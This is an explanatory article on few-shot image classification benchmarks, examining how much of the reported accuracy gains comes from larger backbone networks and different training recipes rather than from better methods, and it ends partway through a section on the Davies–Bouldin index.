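# Backbone Size and Apparent Algorithmic Progress in Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks

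## Few-shot classification, backbones and what a benchmark score measures

Few-shot image classification is the task of recognising new classes of image from one or a few labelled examples of each. A system first trains on many labelled images from a set of base classes. Researchers then test it on novel classes, which were absent from the training data, giving it as few as one labelled example of each. Published accuracies on the standard benchmarks rose steeply in the late 2010s. The systems' neural networks grew over the same years, in the extreme case by a factor of about 300. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the increase came from better few-shot methods and how much from bigger networks.

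### One episode, counted out

Few-shot systems are tested on episodes, which are small classification tasks drawn at random from the novel classes. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) set the pattern that most later work follows. Each episode has N unseen classes with k labelled images of each, and the system must sort further images into those classes. N is the "way" of the episode and k is the "shot".

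In a 5-way 1-shot episode, the program picks five novel classes and one labelled image from each to form the support set. It then draws 15 more images from each class to form a query set of 75 images, whose labels the system does not see. The system assigns each query image to one of the five classes. Its accuracy is the share it gets right, so each image is worth 1.33 percentage points. Random guessing scores 20% on average. A 5-way 5-shot episode has 25 support images but is otherwise the same.

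Tests conventionally use 15 query images per class. *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) followed this convention, while *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) drew 16. It matters more whether the system may look at the query images as a group. Most systems classify each image separately, but a transductive system has more information because it uses all 75 unlabelled images together while it adapts to the episode.

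A single episode is a very noisy measurement because some sets of five classes are much easier to tell apart than others, so researchers average over hundreds of episodes. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, reported 49.42% ± 0.78 for 5-way 1-shot episodes on the most popular benchmark, where the ± gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of 600 episodes. Multiplying 0.78 by √600 and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of nearly 10 points for the accuracies of individual episodes. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, averaged over 1,000 episodes and argued that papers should also report the standard deviation, since a narrow interval around the mean hides this spread. The interval also covers only the variation from sampling episodes. It does not include how much the score could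 change if the network were retrained from another random start or if other novel classes were chosen.

### The datasets

The popular benchmark is mini-ImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues made from the larger ImageNet collection so that experiments would fit in a computer's memory. It has 100 classes with 600 colour images each, at 84 × 84 pixels. They trained on 80 classes and tested on 20. Later work mostly uses a different split, by Sachin Ravi and Hugo Larochelle, with 64 base classes, 16 validation classes for choosing settings, and 20 novel classes. That leaves 38,400 images for training and 12,000 for test episodes. However, Dhillon and colleagues note that several versions of the dataset circulate, and that some authors train on the validation classes too.

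Dhillon and colleagues also describe the three datasets that usually appear beside mini-ImageNet. Chen and colleagues describe a fourth, CUB, which contains only images of birds. The fifth dataset in the table below, Meta-Dataset, comes from *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019).

| Dataset | Images | Base / validation / novel classes | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|---|
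| tiered-ImageNet | 608 ImageNet classes, about 1,300 images each, 84 × 84 | 351 / 97 / 160 | Base and novel classes come from different broad categories |
| CIFAR-FS | 100 classes from CIFAR-100, 600 images each, 32 × 32 | 64 / 16 / 20 | Random division of very small images |
| FC-100 | The same images as CIFAR-FS | 60 / 20 / 20 | Division by broad category, which makes it harder |
| CUB | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | 100 / 50 / 50 | Fine distinctions between similar classes |
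| Meta-Dataset | Ten existing datasets, including ImageNet, handwritten characters and traffic signs | Differs by dataset | Way and shot vary; two datasets serve for testing only |

Meta-Dataset departs furthest from the fixed 5-way format. Its episodes have up to 50 classes and 500 support images, with unequal numbers of images per class. One reason Triantafillou and colleagues gave for building it was that recent methods scored similarly on mini-ImageNet once network capacity was controlled for. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes a later extension that adds MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and uses 600 test episodes for each dataset.

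### A backbone and a rule

Nearly every system in this literature has two parts, a backbone and a classification rule. The backbone is a neural network that maps an image to a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The classification rule then uses the vectors and labels of the support images to assign a class to each query vector. If the backbone maps images of the same unseen class to vectors that are close together, even a crude rule will do well.

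Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest way to build such a system in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*. They train the backbone as an ordinary classifier on all the base classes at once, remove its last layer, freeze the rest, and fit a logistic regression to the support vectors of each test episode. This is a simple baseline, meaning ordinary supervised training followed by a plain classifier or some fine-tuning on the support set.

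A specialised method usually trains the backbone on simulated episodes instead, an approach called meta-learning. The program draws five or more base classes, splits their images into a support set and a query set, applies the method's rule, and adjusts the backbone to reduce errors on the query images. Vinyals and colleagues justified this with the principle that "test and train conditions must match". A "method" here therefore includes both a rule for use at test time and a way of training the backbone, and a new method can raise a score through either.

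ProtoNet, the method of Snell and colleagues, shows how small the rule can be. Write *f* for the backbone and *S*ₖ for the support images of class *k*. The prototype of the class is the mean of its support vectors:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

A query image *x* then gets a probability for each class from a softmax over its distances to the prototypes:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(f(x), c_j))}$$

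where *d* is the squared Euclidean distance. Suppose the five distances are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The nearest class gets a probability of 0.59 and wins. In the 1-shot case the mean is just the vector of the one support image. The rule has no trainable parameters of its own, so everything that ProtoNet learns sits in the backbone. Snell and colleagues also show, by expanding the square, that the rule is a linear classifier with weights 2*c*ₖ and a constant term −‖*c*ₖ‖² for each class. It belongs to the same family as the logistic regression of Tian and colleagues, and differs in how it arrives at the weights.

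Four other specialised methods recur in the comparisons. MatchingNet, from Vinyals and colleagues, classifies a query image by a weighted vote over the labels of the support images. The weights are a softmax over the cosine similarities between the query image's embedding and those of the support images. An optional extra network makes each image's embedding depend on the whole support set.

RelationNet, from Sung and colleagues, replaces the fixed distance with a small second network. This network takes the features of a query image and of a class and outputs a similarity between 0 and 1. It is trained together with the network that extracts the features, with a target of 1 for a matching pair and 0 for any other.

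*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which learns starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on the support set produce a good classifier. Training takes those steps on a simulated episode, measures the resulting loss on the query images, and adjusts the starting weights to lower it. In MAML, the backbone itself therefore changes from episode to episode.

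*Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) introduced MetaOptNet, which fits a regularised linear classifier, typically a support vector machine (SVM), to the feature vectors of each episode's support examples. Fitting the classifier is a convex problem with a single best solution, so the training procedure can compute how that solution would change if the vectors changed, and adjust the backbone accordingly.

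### Three standard backbones

Conv-4, the small backbone, has four identical blocks. Each block has a convolution with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, batch normalisation to keep the values in a steady range, a ReLU that sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step that halves the height and width. The blocks reduce an 84 × 84 image to a 5 × 5 grid with 64 values at each position, or a vector of 1,600 numbers. Counted layer by layer, the network has about 113,000 parameters.

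The label "four-layer network" covers networks of very different sizes. Finn and colleagues used 32 filters per layer on mini-ImageNet to reduce overfitting, which leaves about a quarter of the weights of the usual Conv-4. Lee and colleagues list another four-layer network with 96, 192, 384 and 512 filters. If all its filters are 3 × 3, it has roughly 2.6 million parameters, 23 times as many as the usual Conv-4.

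ResNet-12 has twelve convolutional layers in four residual blocks of three. A residual block adds its input back to its output, which makes deeper networks easier to train. The narrower of the two versions in use has 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters in its four blocks and about 8 million parameters. The wider one, used by Lee and colleagues, has 64, 160, 320 and 640 filters and about 12 million parameters. Input images are normally 84 × 84 pixels, or 32 × 32 for the CIFAR datasets. Tian and colleagues use the wider version and average its output over the final grid, which gives a vector of 640 numbers. Lee and colleagues skip the averaging and keep all 16,000 numbers.

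WRN-28-10 is a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times as many filters as the basic design, with 160, 320 and 640 in its three groups of blocks. Dhillon and colleagues put it at 36 million parameters, about 320 times as many as Conv-4, and they too run it on 84 × 84 images for mini-ImageNet. Image size is a separate choice from the backbone, but when Chen and colleagues moved to residual networks of 18 and 34 layers, they also moved to 224 × 224 images, which have about seven times as many pixels.

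### What goes into a score

Accuracy on mini-ImageNet depends on the backbone, the method and the training recipe. The recipe is everything else about training: augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), regularisation, optimiser, schedule and image size. Lee and colleagues trained the same ResNet-12 with the same SVM method under different recipes. It scored 51.13% on 1-shot episodes with no augmentation or regularisation, and 62.64% with the full set. The make-up of the simulated episodes also matters. Snell and colleagues reached 49.42% by training ProtoNet on 30-way episodes, while Sung and colleagues give 46.14% for ProtoNet with 5-way training.

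ProtoNet's headline result in 2017 was 49.42%, and MetaOptNet's in 2019 was 62.64%, a gap of 13.2 points. Besides using a different method, MetaOptNet had a backbone with about a hundred times the parameters and a training recipe with far more regularisation. The backbone and the recipe are both confounds, meaning additional differences between the compared systems that could explain the difference in their scores. The two headline results alone show only the combined effect of method, backbone and recipe.

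Splitting the gap takes extra runs that change one thing at a time. Lee and colleagues happened to make some, by training ProtoNet in their own code on both networks. It scored 53.47% on Conv-4 and 59.25% on ResNet-12. One can then walk from the old result to the new one in three steps:

$$\underbrace{53.47-49.42}_{\text{recipe: }4.1} \;+\; \underbrace{59.25-53.47}_{\text{backbone: }5.8} \;+\; \underbrace{62.64-59.25}_{\text{method: }3.4} \;=\; 13.2$$

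By this estimate, the method accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The split is rough because Lee and colleagues added label smoothing (a mild form of regularisation) only for the larger network. The share attributed to the backbone therefore includes a small contribution from the training recipe.

The split between method and backbone also depends on the order of the steps, because the two interact: a method's gain depends on the backbone it is used with. The SVM rule scored 3.4 points higher than class means on ResNet-12 but 0.6 points lower on Conv-4, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the method before the backbone would therefore have put the method's share at about zero and the backbone's at almost 10 points. Neither order is the correct one, so a figure for what a method adds has to be reported with the backbone it was measured on.

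## What published result tables can and cannot show

The 13-point gap between ProtoNet and MetaOptNet could be split only because Lee and colleagues had trained ProtoNet on two networks in their own code. Few-shot papers more often print a comparison table, with the new method's scores in the last row and scores copied from earlier papers above it. The copied scores were produced with different backbones and training recipes, and sometimes different versions of the data. These tables are observational data, because nobody assigned backbones to methods at random, and researchers who chose a larger network usually changed other things too.

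### Scores sorted by backbone

Tian and colleagues and Dhillon and colleagues compiled two long tables of this kind. The selection below covers mini-ImageNet results from 2016 to 2019 and includes three methods not yet described. SNAIL processes an episode as a sequence and uses attention to draw on the labelled images. TADAM extends ProtoNet with a small network that rescales and shifts the backbone's features to suit each episode. LEO learns a compact code from which it generates a classifier's weights, and adapts that code to the support set.

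| Backbone | Method | 5-way 1-shot (%) | 5-way 5-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, 32 filters | MAML | 48.70 | 63.11 |
| Conv-4 | MatchingNet | 43.56 or 46.6 | 55.31 or 60 |
| Conv-4 | ProtoNet | 49.42 | 68.20 |
| Conv-4 | Transductive Propagation | 55.51 | 69.86 |
| ResNet-12 | SNAIL | 55.71 | 68.88 |
| ResNet-12 | TADAM | 58.50 | 76.70 |
| ResNet-12 | Transductive Propagation | 59.46 | 75.64 |
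| ResNet-12, wider version | MetaOptNet | 62.64 | 78.63 |
| WRN-28-10 | LEO | 61.76 | 77.59 |

The full table of Tian and colleagues lists twelve earlier methods on four-layer networks and eight on ResNet-12. At one shot, the four-layer methods average 51.3% and the ResNet-12 methods 59.4%, a difference of 8.1 points. The spread within each group is similar in size, at 12.6 points for the four-layer methods and 6.9 for the ResNet-12 methods. Still, the groups barely overlap at one shot, as only one four-layer method beats the weakest ResNet-12 method. Differences between the two groups account for 65% of the variance in the 20 scores at one shot and 48% at five shots.

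Those percentages include the effect of everything that tends to come with a larger backbone. Differences in method also don't explain all the variation within a group. ProtoNet's original score is low for a Conv-4 method, but Lee and colleagues' re-run with a newer training recipe would put it ahead of all but two of the seven other 64-filter methods in the table. Much of the apparent progress on Conv-4 after 2017 could therefore come from better training recipes.

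The pattern of larger backbones scoring higher also stops at ResNet-12. LEO's backbone has about three times as many parameters as MetaOptNet's, and LEO was trained on the validation classes as well as the base classes. When MetaOptNet is trained on the same classes, it scores 64.09%, 2.3 points more than LEO. So these tables fit the idea that four layers were too few, but they don't support a general rule that larger networks score higher.

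### One method on two networks

A method that appears with two different backbones gives a cleaner comparison. Of the ten published methods in the tables of Dhillon and colleagues, only Transductive Propagation appears with two. *Learning to Propagate Labels* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a way to classify the whole query set at once.

The method treats an episode as a graph whose nodes are its images, 80 of them in the 1-shot case. The backbone *f* computes features for each image, and a small extra network computes a length scale σ, which sets how near another image must be to count as similar. The link between images *i* and *j* has the weight

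$$W_{ij} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, d\left(\frac{f(x_i)}{\sigma_i}, \frac{f(x_j)}{\sigma_j}\right)\right)$$

where *d* is a distance. The program keeps only the strongest links of each image and normalises the weights into a matrix *S*. Labels then spread from the support images along the links:

$$F_{t+1} = \alpha S F_t + (1-\alpha) Y$$

Here *Y* holds the known labels, *F* holds the current class scores, and α sets how much a node's scores depend on those of its neighbours. The process converges to (*I* − α*S*)⁻¹*Y*, up to a constant factor, so the program can compute the result in one step. Training on simulated episodes adjusts the backbone and the length-scale network together.

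Moving from Conv-4 to ResNet-12 raised this method's accuracy by 4.0 points at one shot and 5.8 at five shots. The average differences between the two groups of methods were 8.1 and 8.2 points, respectively. For this method, the group averages overstate the effect of the network by a factor of about two at one shot and by less at five. This comparison covers only one method, and the ResNet-12 results do not include confidence intervals or the training recipe.

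The method's rank also changed. To isolate the effect of transduction, Liu and colleagues used the same small network as ProtoNet. On that network, their method led ProtoNet by 6.1 points at one shot and 1.7 at five. On ResNet-12, it led TADAM by 1.0 point at one shot but trailed it by 1.1 at five. Neither ProtoNet nor TADAM is transductive, so both had less information to work with.

### What else changes with the backbone

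The rows of the tables differ in several other ways. The last column below estimates the size of each difference's effect on 1-shot mini-ImageNet where two published scores allow it.

| Difference | Example | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Validation classes added to training | LEO trains on 80 classes, TADAM on 64 | 1.5 points for MetaOptNet |
| Different set of 100 classes | MatchingNet's original set, and the Ravi and Larochelle set | 3.0 points for MatchingNet, but from different code |
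| Make-up of training episodes | ProtoNet with 30-way or 5-way training | 3.3 points for ProtoNet, but from different papers |
| Augmentation and regularisation | None, or the full set, in MetaOptNet | 11.5 points for MetaOptNet |
| Ordinary training on all base classes at once | LEO and TADAM use it, MetaOptNet does not | No estimate |
| Width of the network | "ResNet-12" with 8 or 12 million parameters | No estimate |
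| Image size | 84 × 84, or full-sized ImageNet images | No estimate |
| Use of the query images as a group | Transductive Propagation | No estimate |

The second row shows why MatchingNet has two entries in the earlier table. Snell and colleagues note that the Ravi and Larochelle version of mini-ImageNet contains a different set of classes, not just a new division of the old ones. Dhillon and colleagues print the score from the original MatchingNet paper, while Tian and colleagues print the lower figure that Lee and colleagues credit to Ravi and Larochelle. Both tables list the same method and network.

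Several differences in training coincide with larger backbones. Lee and colleagues note that the early ProtoNet and MAML papers used none of the regularisation methods they tested, and that without these methods MetaOptNet on ResNet-12 falls to about the level of Conv-4. They also note that LEO first trains its wide network to classify all 64 base classes and then freezes it, while TADAM mixes this kind of training with simulated episodes. ResNet-12 and WRN-28-10 results therefore often differ from Conv-4 results in using stronger regularisation or ordinary supervised training as well as a larger backbone.

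Some differences work the other way, such as ProtoNet's larger training episodes, which favour a Conv-4 row. Sung and colleagues trained RelationNet on five classes at a time. Its 1-shot score is 1.0 point higher than ProtoNet's published score, and 4.3 points higher than ProtoNet's score when trained with the same number of classes.

Tuning varies too. Dhillon and colleagues report that some of LEO's settings change by up to six orders of magnitude from one few-shot protocol to another. Correcting only for network size would not remove any of these differences.

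### Empty cells, and the case for leaving them empty

The results table in Dhillon and colleagues' paper has twelve rows for published methods and eight columns, which cover four datasets at one and five shots. Only 44 of the 96 cells contain a score, and MetaOptNet is the only method with scores in all eight columns. The more serious gap is in backbone coverage, since nine of the ten methods have results on only one backbone.

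They did not fill the gaps themselves because re-implementing a method without its original code, they write, is "impractical and often yields results inferior to those published", which readers might judge unfair to the competing method. They add that the empty cells show how inadequate the literature is.

This reason is only partly right. Code for at least two of the methods was available, since Dhillon and colleagues looked up the number of test episodes for MAML and MetaOptNet in the official public implementations. Two of those four researchers also co-wrote the MetaOptNet paper. Re-runs seem to come out worse only in some cases. MatchingNet's re-run scored 3.0 points lower at one shot, though on a different set of classes, while Lee and colleagues' Conv-4 re-run of ProtoNet scored higher than the original at both one and five shots.

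Dhillon and colleagues also re-implemented ProtoNet. An appendix about speed reports 57.29% at one shot and 75.34% at five on WRN-16-4, a wide residual network with 2.7 million parameters, after training that included the validation classes. Elsewhere they mention about 58% at one shot on WRN-28-10. Neither result is in the main tables, which list ProtoNet at 49.42%. Those tables have no published ProtoNet score on WRN-16-4 to check the re-run against, but its one-shot result is 7.9 points higher than the listed score. Including it with a note seems fairer to ProtoNet than leaving it out. They did run their own baseline on Conv-4 and ResNet-12, so it can be compared with other methods' published scores on the same networks.

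### Errors in copying

A score can also change when one paper copies it from another. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists ProtoNet on Conv-4 with 49.4% and 68.2% on CIFAR-FS, and 55.5% and 72.0% on mini-ImageNet. Lee and colleagues report the same four numbers for the opposite datasets, and the original ProtoNet paper confirms their mini-ImageNet figure. The two pairs of columns in the 2022 paper are almost certainly swapped.

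Another row of the same table lists MetaOptNet with an SVM at 61.4% and 77.9% on mini-ImageNet. Those scores belong to a variant that uses ridge regression instead, and the SVM version scored 62.64% and 78.63%. Together the two errors shrink the 1-shot gap between ProtoNet on Conv-4 and MetaOptNet on ResNet-12 from 13.2 points to 5.9. A second table in the paper lists MetaOptNet at 64.1%, its score with the validation classes added. Hu and colleagues' main argument is about pre-training and does not depend on these rows, and they warn that their results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Still, anyone who used the table to compare backbones would get a badly wrong answer.

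Published tables can also mislabel a method's training data or backbone. Lee and colleagues mark ProtoNet's mini-ImageNet result as trained on the base and validation classes together, and Tian and colleagues repeat this. But Snell and colleagues state that they trained on the 64 base classes and used the validation classes only to monitor progress. Both tables also list RelationNet's network as having 64, 96, 128 and 256 filters, while Liu and colleagues describe it as the same 64-filter network that ProtoNet uses. A correction for backbone size based on these tables would use the wrong size for RelationNet.

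### Two tables from 2025

Some recent papers report results for each backbone separately. *CausalFSFG* (Yang, Xu and Peng, 2025) studies the fine-grained tasks of telling apart bird species (CUB), dog breeds and car models. Its method combines features from all four blocks of the backbone instead of only the last. It then rebuilds each query image's features from those of each candidate class and compares the result with that class. The 1-shot accuracies below come from the paper's two main tables. Bi-FRN and C2-Net are earlier methods for the same kind of task.

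| Method | CUB: Conv-4 / ResNet-12 | Dogs: Conv-4 / ResNet-12 | Cars: Conv-4 / ResNet-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet (2017) | 64.82 / 81.02 | 46.66 / 73.81 | 50.88 / 85.46 |
| Bi-FRN (2023) | 79.08 / 85.44 | 64.74 / 76.89 | 75.74 / 90.44 |
| C2-Net (2024) | – | 66.42 / 75.50 | 81.29 / 88.96 |
| CausalFSFG (2025) | 81.94 / 87.05 | 67.56 / 78.79 | 79.96 / 90.71 |

Switching from Conv-4 to ResNet-12 raises ProtoNet's accuracy by 16 to 35 points. On dogs and cars, ProtoNet, a 2017 method, scores higher with ResNet-12 than every method in the Conv-4 table, including the one from 2025. The training episodes also differ, with 30 classes for Conv-4 and 15 for ResNet-12, but that cannot be the main cause of the gain, because ProtoNet still gained 17.8 points when Yang and colleagues repeated the CUB comparison with 5-way training on both networks.

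CausalFSFG's lead over Bi-FRN averages 2.3 points on Conv-4 and 1.0 on ResNet-12 across the three datasets at one and five shots. Yang and colleagues suggest that the stronger network already learns a better data distribution, which leaves less for their method to correct. Part of the drop may be a ceiling effect, because Bi-FRN already reaches 97.49% on cars at five shots. As a share of Bi-FRN's errors, the 1-shot gain is about 8% on dogs with either network. From Conv-4 to ResNet-12, it falls only from 14% to 11% on CUB, but from 17% to 3% on cars.

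How a method's advantage changes with the backbone also depends on which method it is compared with. CausalFSFG compares more favorably with C2-Net on ResNet-12 than on Conv-4 in all four available comparisons. At one shot on cars, it trails C2-Net by 1.3 points on Conv-4 but leads by 1.8 on ResNet-12. These tables give good reason to believe that CausalFSFG beats Bi-FRN on both networks, but they do not establish that gains from better methods generally shrink as the backbone grows.

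*MetaLab* (Qi, Liu and Qiu, 2025) takes the older approach of comparing a new method on a new network with other people's scores. In its mini-ImageNet table, the earlier methods' scores still rise from one backbone to the next. At five shots, they reach 68–76% on small convolutional networks, 78–86% on ResNet-12 and 87–91% on the transformer ViT-Small. The best ResNet-12 score in the table, 86.01%, is 7.4 points above MetaOptNet's from 2019, so scores have also kept rising among networks called ResNet-12.

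MetaLab does not fit the pattern of accuracy rising with backbone size. It converts each image to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and processes the two in parallel in a five-layer network called LabNet. It then links all the images of an episode, including the query images, in two graphs that exchange information over several rounds. MetaLab scores 98.33% with one labelled image per class, while the best earlier method in the table scores 91.39% with ViT-Small and five labelled images per class. Neither a bigger backbone nor more labels can explain this improvement.

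It is hard to tell what does explain the score, because Qi and colleagues report no results for rival methods on LabNet or for MetaLab on ResNet-12. In their own tests, small design changes have very large effects. Accuracy on mini-ImageNet is 83.71%, 78.32% and 98.33% with 48, 80 and 96 channels in LabNet's hidden layers, respectively. On meta-iNat, a benchmark of animal photographs, going from 8 to 15 rounds of exchange raises accuracy from 61.14% to 99.34%. The published training formula also multiplies the links between images by the label of the query image, where one would expect the labels of the support images. This may be only a misprint, and checking the public code should settle this. Running ProtoNet on LabNet, and MetaLab's graph classifier on ResNet-12 features, would show how much of the score comes from the network and how much from the graphs.

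## Experiments that vary the backbone and keep the code fixed

In 2019, Chen and colleagues trained six methods with each of five backbones in one codebase, including combinations that are mostly missing from published tables. They did this on mini-ImageNet and the bird photographs of CUB, at one and five shots, for 120 scores in all. These results are much cleaner evidence than a table of copied scores, though image size is still a confound.

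### Two baselines and four specialised methods

The six methods are MatchingNet, ProtoNet, RelationNet, MAML and two simple baselines that Chen and colleagues call Baseline and Baseline++.

Baseline trains and then freezes its backbone in the same way as the simple baseline of Tian and colleagues. For each test episode, it trains a new linear classifier on the support images in 100 small updates. The classifier scores each class *k* by taking the dot product of that class's weight vector *w*ₖ and the feature vector *f*(*x*).

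Baseline++ goes through the same two stages but scores each class by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s_k(x) = \frac{w_k^\top f(x)}{\|w_k\|\,\|f(x)\|}$$

A learned factor then scales these cosine values, which lie between −1 and 1, before the softmax. In Baseline, the network can raise the score of the right class just by making the feature vector longer. The cosine does not depend on length, so training has to turn the feature vectors of all images in a class towards the same direction *w*ₖ. Chen and colleagues credit this classifier to earlier work and included it to test whether clustering each class's features more tightly would by itself make a simple baseline competitive.

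The backbones are Conv-4, Conv-6 (Conv-4 with two more blocks), and residual networks with 10, 18 and 34 layers. The baselines train for 400 epochs (passes through the base images). The specialised methods train on 60,000 simulated episodes for one-shot tasks and 40,000 for five-shot tasks. Every method uses the Adam optimiser with the same initial learning rate and the same random crops, flips and colour changes. Every score is an average over 600 five-way test episodes.

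### Checking the re-implementations

Chen and colleagues first compared their Conv-4 results on mini-ImageNet with the published ones.

| Method | 1-shot: published / re-run | 5-shot: published / re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no augmentation | 41.08 / 36.35 | 51.04 / 54.50 |
| MatchingNet | 43.56 / 48.14 | 55.31 / 63.48 |
| ProtoNet, large training episodes | 49.42 / 47.74 | 68.20 / 66.68 |
| MAML, first-order version | 48.07 / 46.47 | 63.15 / 62.71 |
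| RelationNet | 50.44 / 49.31 | 65.32 / 66.60 |

None of the specialised methods scored more than 1.7 points below its published result, and MatchingNet scored well above its own after its similarities were rescaled before the softmax. Baseline was the weakest match, at 4.7 points below its published one-shot score.

The published Baseline was trained without augmentation. When Chen and colleagues added augmentation, Baseline rose to 42.11% at one shot and 62.53% at five. The 5-shot result was 11.5 points above the published figure and within 0.2 points of MAML on Conv-4. They concluded that earlier work had "severely underestimated" ordinary training.

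In *LibFewShot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) later re-ran both baselines in separate code with the original settings. All eight of their mini-ImageNet scores on Conv-4 and ResNet-18 were within 2.1 points of those in the 2019 paper.

### What happened as the backbone grew

The methods' 5-shot accuracies on CUB appear to converge. The last row shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst methods.

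| CUB, 5-shot (%) | Conv-4 | Conv-6 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.16 | 73.07 | 81.27 | 82.85 | 84.27 |
| Baseline++ | 79.34 | 82.02 | 85.17 | 83.58 | 84.50 |
| MatchingNet | 75.29 | 77.92 | 83.47 | 84.45 | 86.51 |
| ProtoNet | 76.39 | 82.03 | 85.01 | 86.64 | 87.86 |
| MAML | 75.75 | 78.82 | 80.93 | 83.47 | 83.47 |
| RelationNet | 77.84 | 80.16 | 83.70 | 84.05 | 83.18 |
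| Gap | 15.2 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Nearly all of this narrowing comes from Baseline, which starts 11 points behind the next-worst method on Conv-4 and then catches up. The gap among the other five methods is 4.1 points on Conv-4 and 4.7 on ResNet-34, so they do not converge. The claim has more support at one shot, where the gap falls from 15.2 to 6.2 points with Baseline and from 11.9 to 6.2 without it, largely because ProtoNet rises from 50.46% to 72.94%.

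On mini-ImageNet, the 5-shot gap grows.

| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot (%) | Conv-4 | Conv-6 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.53 | 66.42 | 74.69 | 74.27 | 73.45 |
| Baseline++ | 66.43 | 68.09 | 75.90 | 75.68 | 76.16 |
| MatchingNet | 63.48 | 63.19 | 68.82 | 68.88 | 68.32 |
| ProtoNet | 64.24 | 67.33 | 72.64 | 73.68 | 74.65 |
| MAML | 62.71 | 66.09 | 66.62 | 65.72 | 65.90 |
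| RelationNet | 66.60 | 64.55 | 70.20 | 69.83 | 69.61 |
| Gap | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.3 |

Baseline, Baseline++ and ProtoNet each gain about 10 points between Conv-4 and ResNet-34, while the other three methods gain between 3 and 5, so RelationNet drops from first place to fourth and Baseline rises from last to third. Baseline++ ranks first on every backbone except Conv-4.

The ranking of methods also depends on the number of classes in the test episodes. On Conv-4, RelationNet beats Baseline++ by 0.2 points in 5-way episodes but trails it by 4.3 points in 20-way episodes. Some of this reversal is probably because the specialised methods had trained only on 5-way episodes.

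Chen and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that deeper backbones "significantly reduce the gap across methods including the baseline". In the abstract of the full paper, they limited the claim to datasets with small differences between base and novel classes. This fits their explanation that mini-ImageNet's novel classes are further from the training classes than CUB's are, because mini-ImageNet contains very different objects while CUB contains only birds.

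Some independent evidence for this comes from *Meta-Baseline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which trained a ResNet-12 as an ordinary classifier and then trained it further on simulated episodes. With 64 base classes, the extra stage raised one-shot accuracy by 1.5 points when the base and novel classes came from different broad categories, and by 4.2 points after the team shuffled the classes across categories. Training on episodes seems to help most when the novel classes resemble the base classes.

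But class differences cannot fully explain the mini-ImageNet results. With the same base and novel classes, the 1-shot gap shrinks from 7.2 points on Conv-4 to 4.1 on ResNet-34. The gap between the methods on deep networks must also depend on how many labelled images they get.

### Dividing one difference between backbone and method

Suppose a paper had introduced Baseline as a new method in 2019, run it on ResNet-10, and compared it with RelationNet's score on Conv-4. Its mini-ImageNet table would have shown 74.69% against 66.60%, a gain of 8.1 points. The grid also includes Baseline on Conv-4 and RelationNet on ResNet-10, so one can check how much of that gain comes from the backbone.

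| 5-shot (%) | Conv-4 | ResNet-10 | Gain from backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelationNet | 66.60 | 70.20 | +3.6 |
| Baseline | 62.53 | 74.69 | +12.2 |
| Gain from switching to Baseline | −4.1 | +4.5 | |

As with ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, the split depends on which change comes first. Changing the backbone first goes through RelationNet on ResNet-10:

$$66.60 \xrightarrow{\;\text{backbone } +3.6\;} 70.20 \xrightarrow{\;\text{method } +4.5\;} 74.69$$

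Changing the method first goes through Baseline on Conv-4:

$$66.60 \xrightarrow{\;\text{method } -4.1\;} 62.53 \xrightarrow{\;\text{backbone } +12.2\;} 74.69$$

Switching from Baseline to RelationNet accounts for more than half of the total gain if it comes before the switch to the deeper backbone. If it comes after, it lowers accuracy, though by less than the deeper backbone raised it. The order matters because the deeper backbone adds 12.2 points to Baseline but only 3.6 to RelationNet. The 8.6-point difference is the interaction between the two changes. It appears only when both are in place, so it counts toward whichever change comes second.

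Here the interaction is larger than the advance. It is also well outside the sampling error, which is about ±1.3 points when the four confidence intervals are combined, if the errors are independent.

Averaging the two routes assigns 7.9 points to the backbone and 0.2 to the method, but dividing the interaction equally between them is only a convention. The method still makes a difference despite its small average, since Baseline is clearly worse than RelationNet on Conv-4 and clearly better on ResNet-10.

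### Do deeper features make classes tighter?

Chen and colleagues proposed an explanation for the convergence on CUB. With one or five support images, a classifier depends heavily on which images it gets. If the feature vectors of a class are widely scattered, a support image may lie far from the centre of its class and cause the boundary to be misplaced. A method that pulls the features within each class together therefore helps a lot on a shallow backbone, but helps less on a deeper one if that backbone already produces tighter classes.

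The results for the two baselines on CUB match this prediction. At five shots, the baseline with a cosine classifier beats the other by 15.2 points on Conv-4 but by only 0.2 on ResNet-34. Its advantage also shrinks on mini-ImageNet, but only from 3.9 points to 2.7.

To measure tightness, Chen and colleagues used the Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of how well clusters separate. For *K* classes it is

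$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j \neq i}\frac{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}{d_{ij}}$$

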